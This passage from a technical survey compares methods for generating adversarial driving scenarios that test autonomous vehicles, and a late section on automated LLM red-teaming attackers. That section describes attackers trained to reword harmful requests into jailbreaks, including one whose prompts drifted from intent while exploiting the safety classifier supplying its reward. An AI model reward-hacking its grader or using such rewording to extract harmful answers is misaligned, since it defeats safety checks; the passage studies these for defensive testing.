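| No | Target | Common | The test starts with the target tailgating at speed, and the car ahead brakes sharply for a red light. |
| No | Target | Rare | The test starts with the target tailgating at speed, and the car ahead makes an emergency stop for a loose horse. |
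| No | Attacker | Common | A distracted driver runs into the back of the target while it waits in a queue. |
| No | Attacker | Rare | An oncoming driver swerves across the centre line at the last moment. |

In the tailgating examples, the target is to blame for getting so close, but nothing it does after the test starts can prevent the crash. If we judged avoidability from a few seconds earlier, both crashes would be avoidable.

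### What counts as a way out

Besides the starting moment, a tester has to decide how quickly the target can react, how hard it can brake and what information is available to it.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, judge whether the target can avoid an attack from the moment the attack becomes observable. For a car braking ahead, that is when it starts slowing at more than 2 m/s² and keeps this up for 0.4 seconds. The target must then continue as before for another 0.6 seconds, its reaction time. The attack is avoidable if the target can stay on the road after that without touching anyone, although being hit from behind doesn't count against it.

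*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which treats a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled instant in the last two seconds, the target had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The rule assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² and adds a margin of 1.5 metres, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs 18.8 metres of clear road. The rule is too lenient towards the attacker. If an oncoming car swerves into the target's lane one second before impact, the crash counts as avoidable because the lane was clear a second earlier, even though the target had no reason to brake then. The paper describes its measure as weak evidence that a crash exposes a fault engineers could correct.

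Mei and colleagues put the requirement into the attacker's objective. The attacker should make the target do as badly as possible, subject to

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, \phi') \ge \delta_{\text{safe}}$$

where Π is the set of all driving policies, φ′ is the traffic scene and δ_safe is a minimum acceptable score. Nobody can try every policy, so they test each scene with a single rule-based expert. This can go wrong in both directions. The expert knows in advance where every other vehicle will go, so it may escape from scenes that would defeat any driver without that knowledge. It is also only one driver, and another might escape where it fails.

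Zeng and colleagues' method has the same hindsight problem, because it plans the target's escape with the attacker's whole path already known. They therefore also check whether a fixed braking response, which doesn't use that knowledge, would have been enough.

The set of possible policies needs limits too. A car could avoid nearly every crash by staying parked, and a chatbot could avoid nearly every harmful reply by refusing every request. Mei and colleagues require their expert to both avoid a collision and complete a specified share of its route.

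They then use the expert's results to retrain the attacker by direct preference optimisation, as Li and colleagues did with prompts. Each pair consists of two paths for the attacking vehicle in the same scene, and the preferred path is the one the expert survived. If the expert survived neither, they prefer the one on which it got further.

### FREA and the largest feasible region

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, estimate whether the target still has a way out at every step of an episode, so that the attacker can learn to stop short of closing it off. They begin with a function h, which is −1 while the target is more than 10 centimetres from every other vehicle and 18 otherwise. They then define

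$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t)$$

for a drive that starts in state s. The maximum picks out the worst moment of the drive, and the minimum picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V\* is at or below zero, some policy keeps the target clear of everyone. The set of all such states is the largest feasible region.

To estimate V\*, Chen and colleagues recorded 300,000 steps of automated driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A third came from a program called Expert in ordinary traffic, a third from CARLA's own rule-based driver in ordinary traffic, and a third from Expert facing an unconstrained attacker.

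Chen and colleagues trained two neural networks on these recordings. The first, Q(s, a), estimates the worst value of h to come if the target takes action a and then drives as well as possible. The second, V(s), should equal the lowest Q over all actions. But Q is unreliable for actions that the recorded drivers never took, so they fit V only to recorded actions and weight an error that leaves V too high nine times as heavily as an equal error that leaves it too low. This pulls V towards the Q of the safest recorded action.

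They then freeze V and train the attacker. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a policy according to each action's advantage, a measure of how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. FREA switches between two advantages:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{disruption}} & \text{if the target is inside the region now and at the next step} \\ -A_{\text{infeasibility}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

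While the target can still avoid failure, the attacker learns to disrupt it. Once an action takes the target out of the region, disruption no longer counts in training, and the attacker learns to avoid actions that raise V and favour those that lower it. The published formula omits the minus sign needed for this behaviour, but the text describes it. The rule applies only during training, so the trained attacker can still cross the boundary.

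Under the disruption reward, the attacker earns a point for each metre it gains towards a spot on the target's planned route, plus 15 points for coming within two metres of that spot. It loses 15 points for hitting a bystander and earns nothing for hitting the target.

Chen and colleagues compared FREA with three other attackers at intersections in two simulated towns, with Expert as the target. The first was KING, an earlier method without a feasibility constraint, which they ran in only one town. The second had FREA's reward but no constraint, and the third was penalized for taking the target out of the region.

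| Attacker | Collision rate, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Infeasible distance, Town05 | Collision rate, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 | Infeasible distance, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.67% | 65.97% | 7.54 m | – | – | – |
| Unconstrained | 37.5% | 35.56% | 10.57 m | 30.0% | 51.18% | 12.40 m |
| Fixed penalty | 11.25% | 34.92% | 9.13 m | 24.29% | 45.36% | 9.16 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.10% | 6.25 m | 5.71% | 27.18% | 4.94 m |

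The infeasible ratio covers only episodes that ended in a collision. It is the share of time before the crash the target spent outside the region, so it can't fall to zero. The infeasible distance is the gap between the two vehicles when the target first left the region.

In Town05, the collision rate was more than seven times lower with FREA than with the unconstrained attacker, while the infeasible ratio barely changed, so FREA's main effect there was to cause fewer collisions. The infeasible distance is better evidence that the remaining collisions were easier to avoid, since the target could still avoid a collision until the attacker was about 6 metres away instead of 11. But the percentages are consistent with totals of 80 episodes in Town05 and 70 in Town02, which would mean only about four FREA collisions in each town. The network used to judge what was infeasible was also used to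 train the attacker.

The comparison with the fixed penalty is less decisive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues report only one setting and a larger penalty might have done better. They capped the penalty at 1 point per step and gave 15 points for reaching the conflict spot, so an attacker could spend ten steps outside the region and still gain points overall.

Avoidable attacks can still be unrealistic. The failures that Chen and colleagues publish include one in which the attacker misses the target and reverses to try again, and another in which the attacker crosses a solid yellow line to reach the target.

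### Near-misses and failures

FREA mostly produces near-misses, and whether it still defeats its target depends on the target. The table gives collision rates for Expert, for a learned planner called PlanT, and for a driver that Chen and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic. The Expert figures come from a separate set of runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

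| Target | Town05, ordinary traffic | Town05, FREA | Town02, ordinary traffic | Town02, FREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| PlanT | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning driver | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |

An attacker that always leaves a way out should seldom beat a driver that is good at finding it. We would therefore expect a low collision rate against Expert if FREA worked perfectly, but also if its attacker were not aggressive enough. The second explanation is less likely because FREA raised the weakest driver's collision rate by 28 percentage points in one town and 40 in the other.

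Still, FREA produces few failures for a tester looking for faults in a strong driver. A near-miss is a failure only if the tester defines it as one in advance, as Corso and colleagues did by counting any approach to within half a metre.

Near-misses may be more valuable training data. In ordinary Town05 traffic, a driver trained against FREA collided in 3% of episodes, compared with 11% for one trained in ordinary traffic and 17% for one trained against the unconstrained attacker. The benefit didn't appear in Town02, where all three drivers collided about 40% of the time.

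### ScenePilot and the boundary band

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for attacks that the target could survive in principle but doesn't. It measures whether the target could survive separately from whether it does.

The first signal, σ, estimates whether any driver could still avoid the collision. It starts from the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, then removes the reaction time and assumes both vehicles can brake at full strength. It also accounts for how far the vehicles could move apart sideways before impact. Zero is the limit, below which no combination of braking and steering is supposed to prevent the collision.

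The second signal, φ, estimates how likely the target is to crash given the way it actually drives. A small neural network learns it from simulated encounters. Collisions are rare, so the training signal also rises as the nearest attacker approaches.

Attacks with σ at or above zero and a high φ form what Ruan and colleagues call the boundary band. The attacker maximises φ while keeping σ above a margin ε. As in FREA, training switches to restoring feasibility whenever σ is too low now or at the next step. During training they repeatedly raise ε from 0 to 0.35, and the collision rates they recorded show how quickly failures thin out as the target gets more room:

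| Margin ε | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 7.0% |
| 0.35 | 0% |

Both signals contribute to the full method's collision rate. In a scene where another vehicle runs a red light, attackers limited only by φ caused collisions in 37% of runs, those limited only by σ in 75%, and those using the full method in 93%.

The "physical" limit is cautious about braking. Ruan and colleagues assume that the target can brake at no more than 3.0 m/s², less than half the 6.5 m/s² in *Teach-to-Crash*. At 15 metres per second, a car needs 37.5 metres to stop at the lower rate and 17.3 at the higher. If a stationary obstacle appears 25 metres ahead, the car hits it under the first assumption and stops more than 7 metres short under the second. Ignoring reaction time makes the limit less cautious, but a delay of 0.6 seconds adds only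 9 metres. The band therefore probably leaves out some difficult attacks that a real car could survive.

In the main test, ScenePilot's attacks caused a collision in 89.3% of runs, averaged over eight types of scene and three targets. The best of the seven baselines, which did not include FREA, was ChatScene at 83.1%. Ruan and colleagues trained the attacker for 3,000 episodes on each route and kept the ten most dangerous, so 89.3% is not the rate at which the attacker succeeds. The targets were also weak reinforcement learning drivers that received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, their speed, their rate of turn, and whether a vehicle was in front.

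More capable targets did much better. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 attacks on CARLA Autopilot, the simulator's built-in driver, as it turned left across oncoming traffic, then replayed them on other systems:

| Target | KING | ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Autopilot | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| AIM-BEV, a learned planner given exact positions | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| TransFuser, a learned planner that uses raw sensor data | 0.04 | 0.16 |
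| BehaviorAgent, a rule-based driver | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average of the three reinforcement learning drivers | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Against Autopilot, the difference between 0.11 and 0.09 is two collisions in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The advantage over KING is clearer against the two learned planners. As with FREA, an attacker that must leave its target a way to avoid the collision beats the stronger drivers only occasionally.

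The training results are more impressive. Ruan and colleagues took a driver that crashed in 85.4% of test scenes and trained it further on ScenePilot's attacks, using eight routes for training and two others for testing. Its collision rate fell to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's attacks. Training on ScenePilot's attacks worked better in three of the eight types of scene, equally well in three and worse in two, with the largest gains in lane changes and left turns.

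They evaluated several saved versions of each driver and reported the one with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They set that minimum because too much training can teach a driver simply to stop. Choosing the best version this way probably makes both figures look better than they would in use.

### Does FREA's region depend on the driver?

Ruan and colleagues object that FREA's region is specific to one controller, so it doesn't separate what the target can do from what is physically possible. An attacker confined to such a region would miss the failures worth finding, which are those a better driver could have avoided.

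This is wrong as a criticism of the definition, because V\* takes the minimum over every policy. Chen and colleagues rejected learning the region from the target's own test runs because that would give only part of it.

The criticism has some merit when applied to the estimate. Suppose that in a certain state braking is safe, with a Q of −1, and driving on causes a crash, with a Q of 18. The true V\* is −1 because braking works. If the recorded drivers braked half the time, an ordinary average would be 8.5. FREA's lopsided penalty lowers the estimate to 0.9, but that is still above zero, so the network would place the state outside the region. The estimate falls below zero only if the recorded drivers braked more than two thirds of the time. The region can therefore exclude states where a safe action exists but the recorded drivers seldom took it.

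This might also help explain why FREA so rarely defeats Expert. Two thirds of the recordings show Expert driving. If the estimated region consists largely of situations that Expert can escape, an attacker that stays inside it will mostly cause near-misses with Expert.

The settings also matter. Chen and colleagues also tried setting h to 12 instead of 18 near another vehicle, and with that value the safe action in the example has to make up only 57% of the recordings. They acknowledge that the region is unstable under different settings and attribute this mainly to limited data.

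ScenePilot's σ avoids this problem because it is calculated from a formula, without reference to any driver. But the formula covers only one pair of vehicles at one instant, and someone has to choose the braking limits. A learned region can in principle account for several vehicles and for how a situation usually develops. Neither study checks its boundary against a thorough search for escape routes, so it is hard to say which boundary is more accurate.

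### SaFeR and a model of human driving

SaFeR combines a feasible region with a reference model. Cui and colleagues train the reference model on real traffic recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company, to predict a vehicle's next move as one of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning. Every half second, the attacker considers only the 20 most probable moves and picks the one that brings it closest to the target without taking the target out of the region. If all 20 would take the target out, it picks the least bad one according to V. Because the attacker searches for a move at each step, it doesn't need reinforcement learning of its own.

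They estimated the region as FREA did, using 300,000 new samples of simulated driving. They then tested 1,000 scenes from Waymo's data in two stages. In the first, the target replays its recorded path and cannot react, and the collision rate shows whether the attack is dangerous. In the second, a learned planner drives the target, and the solution rate shows how often the planner copes with the attack.

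| Attacker | Collision rate, target cannot react | Solution rate, target can react |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT, with no feasible region | 0.915 | 0.324 |
| SaFeR without the region | 0.827 | 0.527 |
| FREA | 0.536 | 0.719 |
| SaFeR | 0.761 | 0.865 |

Adding the region lowered SaFeR's collision rate by about 7 percentage points and raised its solution rate by 34. On nuPlan, a second driving dataset, SaFeR again beat FREA on both measures, with a collision rate of 0.757 against 0.590 and a solution rate of 0.801 against 0.691.

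The two-stage test distinguishes dangerous scenes from unavoidable failures better than a single collision rate can. However, attackers score higher on it when they fail to defeat a target that reacts. At a solution rate of 0.865, at most 13.5% of the scenes exposed a weakness in the planner, and some of those may have been impossible to escape. The planner was also one of the two drivers in the data used for SaFeR's region, so it may have been unusually good at finding the escapes that the region allows.

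Limiting the attacker to probable moves can make it less effective. With 10 moves to choose from, the collision rate was only 0.203. With 50 it was 0.794, slightly higher than with 20, but the attacker's speeds differed about three times as much from the recorded speeds. The limit also applies to each move separately, so a long sequence of moves could still be very improbable.

### Regret as a second route

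Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, build avoidability into the reward without drawing a boundary. They reward the attacker with the target's regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the target's score:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, e) = \max_{\pi'} U_e(\pi') - U_e(\pi)$$

Here, e is the scene the attacker creates, π is the target's policy, and U is the total score. If no policy can do well in a scene, both terms are low and the attacker gets no reward.

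Suppose that a car scores 100 for a perfect drive and 0 for a crash:

| Scene | Best possible score | Target's score | Points the target loses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in plain view | 100 | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| A pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van | 90 | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| A pedestrian dives under the wheels | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An attacker rewarded for lost points chooses the dive, while one rewarded for regret chooses the van. A feasible region only separates possible scenes from impossible ones, but regret also ranks the possible scenes by how much the target could improve.

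Since the best possible score is usually unknown, Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent to stand in for the best driver. The attacker builds a scene, both agents try it several times, and the attacker's reward is the second agent's best score minus the target's average. The second agent gets the same reward, so it tries to succeed wherever the target fails. If faster solutions score higher, the attacker does best with the easiest scene that the target can't yet handle. The scenes get harder as the target improves.

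Dennis and colleagues prove that if this training reaches an equilibrium in which the attacker and second agent respond to the target as well as they jointly can, the target's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They don't prove that training reaches such an equilibrium. A target with the smallest worst-case regret also succeeds in every solvable scene, provided that a single policy can do so and that success and failure are clearly separated in score.

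In the first test of PAIRED, an agent had to find its way around obstacles placed by the attacker. A plain attacker, rewarded only for the agent's failure, can succeed by walling off the goal. After training, the agents faced new layouts designed by people. Those trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against the plain attacker succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. In a second experiment, the attacker pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the plain attacker reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED kept the task solvable.

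These results concern training. For testing, PAIRED's main weakness is that the second agent may be no better than the target. If the second agent scores only 25 in the van scene, the measured regret is 5 instead of 70, and the attacker earns little reward for returning to a serious fault. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticises PAIRED's poor estimates of regret.

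Later methods often drop the second agent and estimate regret from the target's record. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common estimates. One compares the highest score the target has ever reached in a scene with the score it predicts. The other averages how far the target's results exceed what it predicted, counting any shortfall as zero. Neither can identify a scene that the target has always failed but a better agent would pass.

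Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked these estimates of regret in a simulated robot navigation task. The first correlated slightly with how often the robot already succeeded, but not with how much it could still learn. The second did a little better but still gave high scores to many scenes the robot had mastered. Training on exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it, so the problem lies in the estimates.

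Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing scenes by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the target's success rate. This score is 0.25 for a scene the target solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times out of ten, and zero for an impossible one. In four environments, training on high-scoring scenes worked better than training on scenes chosen by regret estimates. But *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* points out that the score is also zero for a solvable scene that the target always fails. Testers would most want to find such scenes. The paper's method trains a classifier to recognise solvable scenes, which makes it similar to FREA.

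Even exact regret can mislead if the target can't see everything. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that hidden information or chance can keep regret above some minimum however well the agent learns. Suppose the car approaches a parked van that may hide a child. Slowing down scores 80 either way, while driving on scores 100 if nobody is there and 0 if a child runs out. A car that always slows down has a regret of 20 whenever the van hides nobody, because a driver who knew that would have driven on.

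*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how this can stall training. Once the target has reduced its worst-case regret as far as it can, the attacker keeps presenting scenes where no further reduction is possible, and the target stops learning from scenes where it could still improve. The paper's refined objective lets learning continue in those other scenes. If used for testing, the same attacker would keep reporting that the car slows down for empty vans, which is not a fault anyone should fix.

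## Combining disruption and plausibility in one objective

Researchers disagree about what makes an attack plausible, but they all have to combine plausibility with the disruption reward, because training requires a single score or ranking. How they combine the two affects which attacks training produces, even if the measure of plausibility stays the same.

### Five ways to combine them

Let D(x) be the disruption that attack x causes and P(x) its plausibility, with higher numbers better for both. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

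$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[(1-w)\,D(x) + w\,P(x)\big]$$

The weight w sets the exchange rate between disruption and plausibility. At w = 0.2, one extra point of disruption makes up for losing four points of plausibility. The KL penalty and the penalty for improbable actions in adaptive stress testing both work this way.

Engineers may know how much plausibility they need but not which weight would produce it. They can then set a minimum c for the average:

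$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[D(x)] \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[P(x)] \ge c$$

Training maximises E[D] + λ(E[P] − c), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the training program keeps adjusting. After each batch of attacks it applies

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - \mathbb{E}[P(x)])\big)$$

with a small step size η. So λ rises while the attacks are too implausible on average, and falls once they have plausibility to spare.

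With a fixed threshold, P(x) ≥ c must hold for every attack, not just on average. Engineers usually enforce this by removing the options that would violate it, as Kuutti and colleagues did when they capped their attacker's acceleration.

A gate leaves the attacker free to try anything but withholds the reward unless the attack meets the condition:

$$R(x) = \mathbf{1}[P(x) \ge c]\; D(x)$$

OpenAI's GPT-Red has such a gate, since attacks that break its rules earn nothing.

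Strict priority ranks attacks instead of scoring them. Attack x beats attack x′ if

$$P(x) \ge c > P(x') \quad\text{or}\quad \big(P(x),\,P(x') \ge c \ \text{ and }\ D(x) > D(x')\big)$$

Qin and colleagues extended this idea to a whole list of traffic rules in order of importance.

For the same c, a threshold, a gate and a priority rule all ultimately favour the same attack, but they give the attacker different feedback during training. If an attacker has so far produced only implausible crashes, a gate gives them zero reward. Driving past harmlessly would also earn zero, so the reward doesn't encourage plausible driving. A priority rule ranks driving past harmlessly above an implausible crash, so the attacker is rewarded for that first improvement. A threshold avoids the problem by removing implausible options, but engineers have to know in advance which ones to remove.

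### What a weighted sum misses

Suppose training could produce any of three attackers. One rams the target, one drives normally, and one merges awkwardly enough to make the target fail fairly often.

| Attacker | Disruption | Plausibility | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rams the target | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Drives normally | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
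| Merges awkwardly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No weight selects the awkward merger, because the other two attackers score 1 − w and w, and one of those is always at least 0.5. Yet a tester would probably want the merger most. It is on the Pareto front, which means that no other attacker is more disruptive without being less plausible, or more plausible without being less disruptive. Maximizing disruption with a plausibility floor of 0.3 does select the merger, because the floor excludes the ramming attacker and the merger causes more disruption than the normal driver.

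Whether a weighted sum fails like this depends on the shape of the front. If the merger scored 0.6 on both measures, any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Weighted sums miss attackers where the front curves inward, and engineers seldom know beforehand whether it does. A likely sign is an attacker that switches abruptly from harmless to absurd as they adjust the weight.

A Lagrange multiplier, which also starts from a plausibility floor of 0.3, doesn't solve the problem. The ramming attacker scores 1 − 0.3λ, the normal driver 0.7λ and the merger 0.4 + 0.1λ. When λ is below 1, ramming scores highest, which violates the constraint and pushes λ up. When λ is above 1, normal driving scores highest and λ comes down. At 1, the two tie at 0.7 and the merger scores 0.5. Training may therefore swing between the extremes, or settle on an attacker that rams in 70% of episodes and drives normally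 in the rest. That mixture has an average plausibility of 0.3 and an average disruption of 0.7, so it satisfies the constraint and is more disruptive than the merger.

### Averages and single steps

As the mixture shows, any constraint on an average lets the attacker offset impossible behaviour with ordinary behaviour. Under a rule that at most 5% of attacks may contain an impossible manoeuvre, an attacker could drive harmlessly in 950 episodes out of 1,000 and make an impossible lunge in the other 50. If every lunge causes a crash, the attacker obeys the rule, but all the crashes the engineers see come from impossible manoeuvres and are useless to them.

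The same trade can happen within one attack. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) averages a penalty for violent motion over all the time steps in a vehicle's path. With its formula and settings, a car on an eight-second path of 80 steps adds about 4.0 to its penalty by braking at 9 m/s² for three seconds, which a real car can do in an emergency on a dry road. If the car's speed instead jumps by 3 m/s within a single step, an impossible acceleration of about three times gravity, it adds only 1.4 because the jump is so brief.

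Per-step enforcement removes this trade by requiring

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le c_{\max} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where c measures how badly an action breaks the rule. Nie and colleagues treat the road map like this. A path fails if the vehicle crosses the edge of the road at any step, however well it drives otherwise. Engineers can also enforce such limits during an episode by blocking forbidden actions, or during training by switching the attacker to recovery, as in FREA and ScenePilot.

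The stricter rule has drawbacks. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of satisfying it at each step, it completes an 80-step path without a violation only 45% of the time, so most of its attempts early in training may fail. Any mistakes in the check also add up over the path. A limit on single steps doesn't restrict patterns across steps, as Kuutti and colleagues' attacker showed.

Engineers have also used Lagrange multipliers to train the cars that face the attacks. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) alternates between improving a car's policy and updating two multipliers. One multiplier enforces a constraint that keeps the car's actions close to what they would be without the attack, so the car might brake at 6 m/s² instead of 5 but would not accelerate. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) limits how often a planner breaks traffic rules on average, because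 it could otherwise escape attackers by driving off the road.

Adjusting the multiplier can make training unstable. This happened with two standard methods in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), where the multiplier, which scales each policy update, grew too quickly after safety violations. The comparison used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *World Models as Adversaries* avoids runaway growth by keeping the scale of the reward bounded. With a bounded multiplier, though, the penalty for a violation is again limited, and a large enough disruption reward could outweigh it.

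### Two meanings of reward shaping

Researchers sometimes describe a plausibility penalty as "reward shaping". The term also has a stricter meaning that is almost the opposite. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can speed up learning without changing the best policy. Their method uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds

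$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over an episode of T steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the other term vanishes in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. For it to vanish in a task that ends, the potential must be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. In both cases, every policy receives the same total extra reward.

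In the crosswalk example, let Φ be minus the distance in metres between the pedestrian and the car, and let γ be 1. One pedestrian starts 10 metres away, moves to 6, retreats to 9 and then advances to 2. The extra rewards are 4, −3 and 7, plus 2 when the episode ends and the potential returns to zero, for a total of 10. A pedestrian who stands still gets nothing until the end and then gets 10. Because the totals are equal, the potential gives the attacker no net reward for approaching the car. Its only benefit is earlier feedback, if approaching tends to lead to a collision.

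If the pedestrian earned one point per metre of approach and lost nothing for retreating, it could collect points forever by stepping back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that didn't come from a potential. With a potential, individual steps in a loop may still earn extra reward, but according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no policy can raise its total by looping.

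A plausibility penalty has to change the best policy, since without it the best attacker may be one that rams the target. Potential-based shaping is meant to leave the best policy unchanged, so a penalty written in that form would leave a fully trained attacker as implausible as before. Converting other rewards to potential-based form is also risky. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how researchers found a way to convert any reward to this form, and how later work showed that the conversion could still change the best policy.

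Potentials are more useful for rewarding disruption. If the usual reward for getting close to the target comes from a potential, it speeds up training without making closeness a goal. Kuutti and colleagues instead reward their attacker at every step for a short gap, so it does best by staying close for as long as possible, whether or not the target crashes.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) covers rewards with a separate number for each objective. The cancellation above applies to each number separately. A potential added to the disruption reward shifts every attacker's total by the same amount, so the Pareto front moves but the same attackers stay on it.

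### An intent gate for language models

Gates have recently become important for attackers that rewrite harmful requests. Such an attacker starts with a request that the target should refuse and rewords it to get an answer. If the reward depends only on how harmful the reply looks, the reworded request may be for something else.

In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that without a gate, their attacker's reward kept rising during training while its prompts lost the original intent. In one example, the request was for a social security number, but the final prompt contained only instructions for formatting the reply. They think the attacker had learned to exploit the safety classifier that supplied its reward.

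Their remedy is

$$R = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{sim}(a, r) > \tau\big]\; R_{\text{judge}}(r, y)$$

where r is the request, a the attacker's prompt and y the target's reply. The function sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and τ is the threshold. The classifier's score, R_judge, is 0 for a safe reply, ½ for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one.

Earlier gates compared the request with the reply. That is a more direct check, but it requires running the target even on off-topic prompts. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead compare the request with the prompt, which takes less computation. They justify the change by assuming, as an approximation, that the reply's meaning varies smoothly with the prompt's. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't make the two checks interchangeable, and rely on a measured correlation between them.

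On a standard set of harmful requests, the attacker succeeded in 92.8% of attempts, averaged over five targets, according to the classifier that had supplied its reward. The success rate was 86.3% when GPT-4.1 judged the attempts instead. For an earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the corresponding rates were 27.5% and 21.6%. The gate doesn't account for all of this success, because the attacker also draws on a library of known attack techniques. Removing the library lowered success by an average of 36.5 percentage points on three targets. The published ablations don't include a success rate without the gate.

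The gate also checks only whether a prompt stays close to the request in meaning, which is narrower than plausibility. A prompt can pass even if no user would phrase it that way. The gate may reject some realistic attacks too, since a person who wants to hide a harmful purpose will try to write something that doesn't resemble it.

Training with a gate also needs a good starting point. Zhang, Li and colleagues sample 16 prompts for each request and reward each prompt relative to the rest of its group. If only 1% of prompts both pass the gate and get an unsafe reply, 85% of groups contain no success, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Zhang, Li and colleagues probably avoid most of this problem by first training the attacker to imitate examples.

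Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, train a similar attacker without an intent gate. Its reward is the negative of the target's reward, plus a bonus for separating its private reasoning from its prompt. The target gains r_harm for a safe reply and loses it for an unsafe one. When the original request is harmful, the target also gains r_ref for refusing and loses it for answering. This gives the attacker three possible results, leaving out the format bonus:

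| What happens to a harmful request | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|
| The target gives a harmful answer | r_harm + r_ref |
| The attacker turns the request into a harmless question and the target answers it safely | −r_harm + r_ref |
| The target refuses | −r_harm − r_ref |

The attacker therefore scores better by abandoning the request than by pursuing it and being refused. A harmful answer still gets the highest reward, so a capable attacker has a reason to keep trying. But when the target nearly always refuses, the reward encourages the attacker to drift away from the request, which an intent gate would prevent.

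### SAGE and its map rule

Nie and colleagues use strict priority in SAGE, their generator of driving attacks. They object that a weighted sum makes driving through a building merely less desirable than staying on the road, when a path through a building is invalid.

SAGE starts from a network that predicts how vehicles will move, trained on real traffic. For each scene the network proposes 32 paths for the attacking vehicle. SAGE then builds pairs of paths and trains the network to prefer the better one, by the same preference training that Mei and colleagues used to keep attacks avoidable. A path that stays on the road and hits no stationary object always beats one that doesn't. If both paths comply, the winner is the one with the higher

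$$R_{\text{pref}} = w_{\text{adv}}\,R_{\text{adv}} - w_{\text{real}}\,P_{\text{real}}$$

provided that the difference exceeds 0.2. R_adv is up to 10 points for a collision, with more for an earlier one, and at most 1 point for a near miss. P_real is a penalty that combines violent motion with odd behaviour, such as spinning on the spot. So SAGE gives the map strict priority but still trades disruption against realism by a weighted sum.

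To avoid retraining for every new trade-off, Nie and colleagues train just two versions of the network, called experts. One has weights of 0.9 for disruption and 0.1 for realism, and the other has the reverse. They then average the parameters of the two networks:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

The tester sets λ, which is not a Lagrange multiplier. The two networks can be averaged because they began as the same network and have changed only a little. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. In tests, averaging the parameters gave a better trade-off than averaging the experts' paths or their scores for possible destinations.

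The averages are also close to those from separate training. At the middle setting, the blended network caused a collision in 50.4% of scenes, with a behaviour penalty of 0.48. A network trained with weights in the ratio 3 to 7 caused a collision in 50.7%, with a penalty of 0.44.

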